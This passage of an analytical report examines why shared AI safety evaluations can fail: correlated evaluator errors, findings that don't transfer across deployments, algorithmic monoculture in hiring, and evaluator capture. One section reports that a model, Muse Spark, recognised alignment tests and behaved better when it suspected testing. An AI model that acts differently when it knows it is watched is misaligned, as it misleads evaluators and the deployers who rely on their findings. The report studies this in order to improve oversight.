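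Joint failure is worse when deployers have nothing to switch to. A bank that finds a serious flaw in its model will want to move the work to another developer's model. If the same evaluator used the same tests on both, the bank has little reason to think the second model is better. METR's study covered four leading developers in one exercise, so a gap in its method could have left the same doubt about all of them. Patients who switched from valsartan to losartan, a related medicine, faced a similar problem when a recall of losartan began as well.

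When deployers adopt a model one after another, those harmed first can warn the rest. A favourable shared evaluation may remove that protection by giving them all the confidence to start in the same month. A warning also depends on the first victims noticing the harm, and patients taking contaminated valsartan had no way to notice it.

Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents are a smaller example from AI. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August. If someone had recognised it at the time, they might have checked the partner's other tests months earlier.

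Sometimes the harm also grows faster than the number of organisations affected. For example, a region might have twenty hospitals that each treat 100 patients a day and could take ten more. If a software flaw stops one hospital from treating patients for a day, the other 19 have 190 spare places for its 100 patients. Everyone gets treated if the hospitals fail one at a time on twenty different days, but 2,000 patients have nowhere to go if all twenty fail on the same day. The same can be true of security flaws. An attacker who learns that a model leaves a certain security check out of the code it writes can use the same attack on every firm whose code has the gap, so attackers have reason to put much more effort into a widespread gap than a rare one.

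Separate evaluations protect the region less than one might expect. If no flaw in the 100-flaw example needs deep access, an average of 14 of the 20 deployers miss each findable flaw. If such a flaw then stopped 14 hospitals on one day, the other six would have room for 60 of the 1,400 patients and would turn away 1,340. That is fewer than the 2,000 turned away if all 20 hospitals stop, but practically all 85 of these flaws would remain at one hospital or another, compared with only 17 after the pooled evaluation. Separate evaluations protect the region better only if the six hospitals that found the flaw warn the other 14.

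## Why separate evaluators miss the same flaws

Most of the calculations so far assumed that separate evaluators err independently. If their errors overlap, a deployer learns less from several evaluations than it would if the errors were independent. A statistical formula gives a rough estimate of how much less.

### The effective number of evaluators

The formula comes from survey research, where ten people in one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers would. For a group of n evaluators:

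effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between two evaluators' errors, averaged over all pairs of evaluators. Measuring it involves giving all the evaluators the same set of flaws and recording a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each find. The correlation between two evaluators is 0 if one's misses don't help predict the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same flaws.

Averaging evaluators' results reduces error because their individual errors partly cancel out. With n independent evaluators, the variance of the average error is a single evaluator's variance divided by n. If any two evaluators' errors have correlation ρ, less cancels out, which multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The group is then only as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent evaluators.

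Nine evaluators with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.391 are equivalent to about two independent evaluators, because 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

| Average correlation (ρ) | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 20 evaluators | Most that any number can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

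The limit in the last column is 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.391, increasing the number of evaluators from nine to twenty (the number of deployers in the 100-flaw example) adds almost nothing.

The chance that every evaluator misses a flaw depends on how good each one is, not only on the effective number. If two evaluators each miss half of all flaws and their errors are independent, 25% of flaws get past both. With a correlation of 0.391, that share rises to 0.25 + 0.391 × 0.25, or about 35%.

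### How often AI judges make the same mistake

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested AI judges, language models that grade or label text. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

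All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one pair. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%.

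Some of these errors may be reasonable answers, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, the second label is still a reasonable answer. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Rewording the instructions hardly changed the result, and asking the models to reason step by step made it slightly worse. People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between four and six independent ones.

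Newer and better models still make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different companies were no more independent than judges from the same one. The average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models.

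Adding weaker models helped more. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models, which anyone can download, to a panel of six leading ones. The open models were right only about two-thirds of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with the leading models' errors. The effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83, and the majority vote improved from 90.0% to 91.5%, though a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok did better, at 93.3%. On a second set of 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel beat every other panel in the study.

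An earlier and much larger study also found that better models share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would give one-third. That is a somewhat harsh baseline, because a good exam question has a tempting wrong answer that would attract even unrelated models. The link between accuracy and shared errors is harder to dismiss, because it holds even for models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

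Correlated judges can still be useful together. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three sets of instructions each to check labels on product descriptions for Amazon. The 21 combinations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority vote beat each one alone. An expert who reviewed 100 cases in which all 21 agreed didn't overturn any. Agreement is probably more trustworthy here than in Kohli's experiment because checking whether a product description mentions a silver finish, for example, is a clearer task.

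All four studies tested AI models on tasks with an answer key, and none tested whole evaluation teams. Teams such as METR and Apollo Research decide for themselves what to look for, and their staff can follow up anything odd. Their errors may overlap much less than those of AI judges, or more if they all overlook the same kind of risk. The 2.18 figure therefore doesn't measure the number of independent evaluators in the AI industry. A developer could get a better estimate by planting 50 flaws in a model and recording which ones each team misses.

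Even a low measured correlation wouldn't prove that evaluators are independent. In one test, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key to add errors shared by a group of judges with the same bias. When these errors made up 20% of the pairs, the correlation between the judges' votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges had risen from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent even though its majority was wrong more often.

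### Programs written separately

People who work separately also make the same mistakes. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on the output. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

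Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

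Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that their statistics imply if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which would work with perfect arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

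Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If that is right, the flaws left for AI evaluators to find may be largely the kind that most people overlook, because the developer has already fixed many of those that ordinary tests find.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Separate versions can still catch faults. By Knight and Leveson's own counts, about four in five of the individual failures happened when no other program failed, so comparing the output with a second program's would have exposed them. One bad program accounted for half of all the failures. The method has attracted new interest because AI has made code cheap to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*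 (2026). A firm that asks the same model for three versions should probably expect more shared faults than Knight and Leveson found in versions written by 27 people.

### Failures in the same audit office

An evaluator can also repeat its errors across clients. Francis and Michas's *The contagion effect of low-quality audits* (2013) studied local offices of accounting firms where at least one client had overstated its earnings and later had to correct them downward. In the year of the overstatement, the office's other clients also had less reliable earnings, as measured by the part of their profits that neither cash nor normal business explained. The effect lasted up to five years, during which the office was also likely to have new clients that needed corrections.

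Francis and Michas conclude that some audit offices have lasting problems with their audits. Lenient offices may also attract companies that want leniency. Either way, anyone relying on such an office's reports has reason to worry. A bank that relies on METR's work on both OpenAI and Anthropic should look again at the work on one if METR missed something serious at the other.

### What AI evaluators have in common

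Evaluators from different organisations may still work in much the same way. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) illustrates how much developers already share. Meta tested its model for chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of human control, risks that other developers' reports also cover. It compared the model's results with scores that Anthropic and OpenAI had published for some of the same cybersecurity tests, and it used language models to grade some of the answers.

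The outside evaluators share some of these things with the developers and with each other. Any of them could hide the long-document flaw, or a flaw like it, from everybody:

| What evaluators may share | How it could hide a flaw from all of them |
|---|---|
| Tools | The software that runs the tests cuts off very long documents |
| Test sets | The standard tests contain only short documents |
| AI graders | The grader overlooks the same missing item as the model and marks the summary complete |
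| Threat models (accounts of how AI could cause serious harm) | Everyone tests for help with weapons, and nobody for missing allergies |
| Staff backgrounds | Nobody on the team has worked in a hospital and knows how long patients' records get |
| Terms of access | The developer withholds the same logs from every evaluator |

Evaluators have good reasons to share some tests, since a common test lets a bank compare two models and a good test takes a lot of work to write. They can replace their test sets and graders fairly easily, but they have little control over the terms of access, which the developer sets.

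Studies of AI judges give particular reason to distrust AI graders. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's and found that each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself. If the judge and the model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. The problem was often worse when the judge and the model came from the same company. Two evaluators with excellent but entirely different staff could therefore report the same false result if they used the same grader.

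Cheap grading could hide this problem behind many results. Hill (2026) argues in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* that organisations may run far more machine evaluations as the price falls, but that these can share evidence, criteria and errors. A hospital might then receive a report with 200 favourable scores that all depend on one grader's criteria for a good summary.

### When the model recognises the test

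Some flaws go unnoticed because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can mislead every evaluator whose tests are recognisable, even if those evaluators have little else in common. Adding more evaluators does little to expose the problem if the model can recognise their tests too.

Apollo Research tested Muse Spark before its release in April and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. The model often called a scenario an alignment test, and even named Apollo. These were Apollo's internal tests, so keeping the questions private evidently isn't enough to prevent a model from recognizing an evaluation if the scenarios look like tests.

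Meta then used an AI classifier to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected it was being tested. The classifier flagged 17.6% of samples from publicly available tests and 1.0% from internal ones. The model may have picked up information about the public tests during training, or Meta's internal scenarios may have been more realistic. Either way, evaluators who rely on the same well-known tests are likely to share this problem.

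The model did not usually behave differently when it showed suspicion. Meta found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or affected its decision to release the model. In one of the three, Meta asked the model questions about images but left the images out. The model made up an answer 32% of the time when it showed no suspicion and 14% of the time when it did. A hospital that saw only the lower figure would underestimate how often the model invents answers.

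These figures don't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. Some images may have been so obviously missing that the model both suspected a test and declined to answer. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so Meta's search probably missed some cases. The figures also cover only the first version of Muse Spark, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* deals with its successor.

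Tests that look like ordinary work should reduce the problem, and so should training logs and records of what the model did when nobody was testing it.

### Which differences between evaluators add information

The results for the AI models from different companies and the programs from different universities suggest that using a different evaluator adds little by itself. Giving the same AI grader new instructions doesn't help much either. At Amazon, Scarinci and colleagues got 91.8% accuracy from three different models with one set of instructions each, and 89.9% from one model family with three sets. If two evaluators run the same public tests with the same grader and the same access, the second report is mostly useful for catching slips in the first.

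Evaluators who use different kinds of evidence probably add much more, as a customer's laboratory test did with valsartan. For AI models, one evaluator might read training logs while another has nurses check summaries of real patients' notes. Human graders can add information when other evaluators use AI graders. Tests written by people who worry about different harms can too. None of the studies has measured how much these differences reduce shared errors between evaluation teams, so this is an inference from how such errors arise.

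The second evaluator doesn't need to be as good as the first. Suppose a deployer's current evaluator misses half of all flaws. One candidate for the second evaluator also misses half, and its errors have a 0.42 correlation with the first's, the same as between leading AI judges from different companies. Together, the two miss 0.25 + 0.42 × 0.25, or about 36% of flaws. The other candidate misses 60%, but the correlation is only 0.07, the same as between leading and open models. That pair misses about 32%. With these correlations, the weaker candidate is the better choice unless it misses more than about two-thirds of flaws.

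A weaker evaluator can still be useful because a deployer doesn't have to take a majority vote. If one evaluator finds that a model left out a patient's allergy, and others can reproduce the error, it doesn't matter how many evaluators missed it. A weaker evaluator may raise more false alarms, which take time to check. But a few nurses using the hospital's longest records could be the best second evaluator the hospital could get, even if they were much worse than METR at nearly everything METR tests for.

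## From one evaluated model to many different deployments

Even an evaluator who found every flaw in a foundation model would not have examined the system a hospital uses. Larkfield, the invented company that summarises patients' notes, gives the model instructions, connects it to the hospital's records, filters its answers and shows them to clinicians, who may or may not check them. These additions can interact in harmful ways. Neumann and Singh give the example of an imaginary support chatbot in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's AI service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about an employee who was only having a bad afternoon. A test of the language model alone would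 not have revealed this failure.

For real measurements, the best place to look is a simpler kind of AI, which one company sold to hundreds of hospitals.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs and that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that predicts it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who gets sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

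*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a University of Michigan study, tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospital and found an AUC of only 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays. About 12% of those alarms were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Among the patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly.

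Much of the gap came from what Epic chose to measure. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician ordered tests or treatment. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition. But an alert is not much use once the doctor already suspects sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the same problem in a later study of 77,000 patients.

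Epic replied that a higher alarm threshold would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but made the model miss even more patients.

Because the definitions differed, the 2021 study is weaker evidence about how much hospitals vary. Better evidence comes from a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's AUC for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, and the values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Among the other Epic models they reviewed, those for readmission and end-of-life care also fell short of Epic's figures,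 but the one that predicts patient deterioration had an average AUC of 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. This time the results were about as good as Epic's own (0.83 to 0.86) or better:

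| Version 2 of Epic's model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

All four systems had first adjusted the model to their own past patients, so a hospital can't learn from the study how well the model works without that step. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

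### Where a finding stops

The spread between hospitals is consistent with the argument by Kalkar and colleagues that a finding should apply to a particular service or decision process, never to a developer, brand or family of models. They argue that it should not automatically carry over to another workplace, workflow, group of users, jurisdiction or important use, because a system's performance and risks change with its setup and surroundings. Whether a model needs an independent evaluation also depends on its use. It may need one if it screens job applicants but not if it only drafts emails.

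The most obvious change is the version. Wong and colleagues ran both versions of Epic's model on the same patients, and version 1 had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84, while version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. A hospital that rejected version 2 because of the 2021 study would have made a mistake. An update can also make a model worse, so a finding about one version is only a reason to expect something similar from the next.

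Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model just as much. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten language models pairs of invented job applicants and asked which one to call for an interview. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. IBM's Granite 4 showed no age bias before post-training, but afterwards it was 10 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant over 45 than one under 35. Its bias against applicants with distinctively Black names almost disappeared. An evaluator who had tested only the earlier model would have been wrong about both biases. Most deployers change a model far less than this, but they can do supervised fine-tuning, which was the source of the age bias in the one model family whose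 intermediate stages Bone and colleagues examined.

Instructions and tools are best judged together. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents happened because the instructions described a simulation while Claude had a real internet connection. A model-level finding about how Claude behaves in simulations would not have covered that combination. Instructions alone can also create a flaw. If Larkfield tells the model to keep every summary under 200 words, it may omit an allergy that it would have included in a longer one.

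An identical model can perform differently depending on the data a deployer feeds it. Michigan needed an alarm threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and would have missed many more if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues had to leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients for this reason, but only 10% of Emory's. Testing at Epic could not have shown how quickly a particular hospital's laboratory works.

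Results also vary with the people a system serves. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston. Among patients without sepsis, fewer than 1% of those under 34 would have set off a false alarm, compared with about a third of those over 69. Neither a children's clinic nor a geriatric ward could predict its own results from the overall AUC of 0.86.

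Finally, a system's performance depends on how people act on its output, and a human check that people usually count as a safeguard can make it worse. The AUC of 0.86 comes from a common method that uses one score for each patient, the highest before sepsis began or, if the patient never had sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Nurses can't know at the time which score will be the highest. When Tuttle and colleagues judged predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every true one. Hospitals often let staff silence an alarm for some hours. When the researchers simulated this with an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance, because early false alarms had silenced later real ones.

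### What does carry over

If no finding ever transferred, a shared evaluation would be nearly useless, and each deployer would need its own. Kalkar and colleagues object only to assuming that findings transfer automatically. Their objection does not rule out transfer when a deployer has good reason to expect a finding to hold in its own system.

A dangerous capability is the clearest example. If an evaluator shows that a model can write working attack code, every product built on that model contains the capability. A filter may block it, or the product may lack the tools to run the code, but the filter could fail and the deployer could add tools. Failing to get the model to write attack code is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because someone with better instructions or a little fine-tuning might succeed.

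Some ordinary weaknesses also recur across models and sites. All ten post-trained models in the study by Bone and colleagues, each developed by a different organisation, favoured younger applicants by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. An employer using an eleventh model would be unwise to assume that it is free of this bias. The 2021 finding about Epic's model also held fairly well elsewhere. At each of the nine hospitals studied later, the AUC was below the bottom of Epic's reported range. The finding did not hold everywhere, though, as the original version reached an AUC of 0.84 at the best site in Wong and colleagues' comparison, which used yet another definition of sepsis.

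A finding that a model has a flaw usually applies to products built on it more reliably than a finding that it has none. The flaw remains unless developers remove it, and they can introduce new ones in many ways.

### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

A flaw that does carry over reaches every product built on the model, and some people will encounter it more than once. A patient mostly deals with one hospital, but a job applicant may face the same model at twenty employers. This repeated exposure creates a problem even if the model is good and everybody has evaluated it correctly.

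Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose candidate A would be worth $100,000 to either firm, candidate B $20,000 and candidate C nothing. An evaluator either ranks them correctly or overlooks A's strengths and produces the order B, C, A. Each firm's staff rank the candidates correctly half the time, independently of the other firm's staff, while the algorithm ranks them correctly 70% of the time.

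B always gets a job, and A gets one unless both firms overlook A. If both firms use their own staff, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If both use the algorithm, they overlook A together 30% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows:

| | The other firm uses its own staff | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own staff | $47,500 | $44,500 |
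| This firm uses the algorithm | $60,500 | $45,000 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and get $45,000 each, although they would have got $47,500 each if both had kept using their less accurate staff. The combined total is highest, at $105,000, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its staff.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen however accurate the staff are, under two conditions. The first is that the firm choosing second does better when its rival is less accurate. The second is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Then there is always an algorithm, more accurate than the staff, that both firms would rationally adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off. But a sufficiently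 accurate algorithm is better for everyone. In the example, both firms would gain from sharing one that was right 80% of the time.

The loss also has a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) generalises the model and shows that firms acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total. The paper calls this "close to optimal", which seems generous because up to half the value could still be lost. In the example above, the firms get $90,000 of a possible $105,000.

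An evaluator could do nothing about this loss. If either firm had commissioned a study of the algorithm, the firm would have learned that the algorithm was more accurate than its staff and would have adopted it.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines data from employers that shared a supplier, pymetrics. The company asked job applicants to play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, then recommended some of the applicants to employers. The data covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics used 555 different models for the 1,746 positions and trained them on people already doing the job. However, it reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so an applicant who scored poorly on one model was likely to score poorly on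 the next.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If their decisions had been independent, roughly 3% of people would have been rejected for all four positions (0.418⁴) and about one in 6,000 for all ten. These estimates are rough because some positions were much harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for those differences and still found far more people rejected for every position than independent decisions would produce.

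It is harder to say how much of this is due to the shared supplier. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, where rejections by different firms were close to independent. But the invented applications were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and several employers may turn down the same person for the same good reason. Bommasani and colleagues also did not measure whether the games predict job performance, so some of the repeated rejections could be correct.

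Few applicants seem to have been rejected everywhere. When pymetrics ran 939 of them through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. However, applicants would have needed to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

The same data shows how an average across deployments can hide a problem in some of them. US regulators look more closely when one racial group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Researchers at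 pymetrics had earlier looked only at the average and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

Language models may cause more job applicants to be rejected repeatedly. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models usually preferred the rival candidate. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, whereas coin tosses would have excluded about 1%. The share rose mainly because post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so they agreed more often. That is mostly good for employers, but the age bias is harder to defend, since 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. The ten models came from different developers, so an employer can't rely on switching suppliers to avoid the problem. AI judges from different companies also make many of the same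 errors.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) reasonably replies that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing one only changes who those ten are. This reply works for jobs because somebody else gets the place, but it doesn't work for the long-document flaw, since no other patient benefits when a summary omits an allergy.

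### What more evaluations cannot change

More evaluations can reduce the harm from not knowing about a flaw, but they can't directly reduce the harm from the flaw itself, which lasts until the developer repairs it or deployers find a way around it. All ten models that favour younger applicants will keep doing so however many reports are published. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's case there is no flaw to repair, because the loss comes from two firms getting the same ranking.

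Some shared errors also come from the training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers several models trained on the same data, which happens to include nobody from a small group of qualified people. All the models may then reject every member of that group, since nothing in the data shows that they are qualified. If the group makes up one in 1,000 applicants, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it entirely about 37% of the time. With 5,000 applicants, the chance is 0.7%. Training more models on the same 1,000 people would not help. Retraining can help with other errors, which come from random choices made during training, and the paper shows when this works.

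An evaluator can still notice that the group is missing and persuade someone to collect more data. But an employer that examines only its own applicants can't see that the people it rejects are also being turned down everywhere else. Bommasani and colleagues could see this pattern because pymetrics gave each applicant a single ID across all 156 employers and had agreed not to edit, restrict or veto the research.

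## Who pays the evaluator and who controls the findings

Unlike pymetrics, Anthropic and OpenAI keep some control over what outsiders publish about their models, and Anthropic pays at least one of its evaluators. These arrangements can lead to capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the interests of the party it evaluates. A captured evaluator might find that a model drops items from long documents and call this a minor limitation, or agree to leave long documents out of the evaluation.

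### How capture happens

Payment is the best-known way to influence an evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare today's AI evaluations to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Even without bribery, a strict agency would lose business to a lenient one. Risky mortgage securities received top ratings, and investors who relied on those ratings lost money when the housing market collapsed.

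Fixing the fee in advance is only a partial solution. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on an audit's results, but note that an auditor may still believe future work or continued access depends on a favourable finding. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company, and that the field move away from direct payment before growing much larger.

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the developer for access. In its report on four developers last spring, METR admits that its need for strong working relationships with companies affected its work. It let each company withdraw silently partway through, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions,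 and leaving out weak claims is partly good practice, but a bank choosing between two developers would have wanted the comparison. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models can lose access or face legal threats, which puts those without an agreement in a weaker position.

Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group of people. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. That standard may be unrealistic for now, since few people can evaluate a leading model and many of them know each other, but Gyges has a point, because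 it's harder to write a damning report about a friend's work.

A developer can try to buy its evaluator. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to press coverage that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is a good sign for its independence, but other evaluators may now wonder whether a developer will want to buy them.

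An evaluator may also have helped design what it later judges. METR, a mild example, says on its website that it prototyped a way for developers to scale up their safeguards as their models become more capable, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. METR now assesses risks at some of those companies. Its reviews have been critical and show no sign of leniency, but it might be slow to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake. An evaluator that also sells a developer advice on fixing its controls has a more serious conflict, because a bad report would reflect badly on the evaluator's own work. Kalkar and colleagues would ban evaluators from selling such advice to the companies they evaluate, as US law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients.

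The last route is control over publication, which can make even an honest evaluation misleading.

### What changes when many deployers share the evaluator

Sharing an evaluation gives a developer more reason to influence the evaluator. Suppose that each deployer pays a developer $50,000 a year, and that a damaging finding would make one in ten of the deployers who read it leave. If one deployer reads the report, the finding costs the developer $5,000 a year on average. If a thousand read it, the cost is $5 million, so the developer has a thousand times as much to gain if the evaluator softens the finding. If the evaluator gives in, the report misleads all thousand deployers.

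A favourable report may soon have legal value too. Under Connecticut's pilot, companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If a hospital sued over a missing allergy, the company might then use the favourable report in its defence.

Sharing can also protect an evaluator. If the thousand deployers split a $1 million fee, each pays $1,000, so the evaluator risks little money by annoying any one of them. A developer that pays the whole fee has much more influence. Widely read reports also get more scrutiny. Anyone can read METR's public reviews and complain about them, as Gyges does, but few people could compare the reports in the Delve affair.

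These protections work only if the deployers want accurate findings. A bank that has built its customer service around a model may prefer a favorable report to an accurate one, especially if it needs the report mainly to satisfy its regulator.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires its more polluting plants to be audited every year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

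Their experiment covered 473 plants, of which they randomly chose 233 for the new system. It changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the plant no longer controlled their income.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants to repeat a random sample of the measurements (back-checks).
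- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

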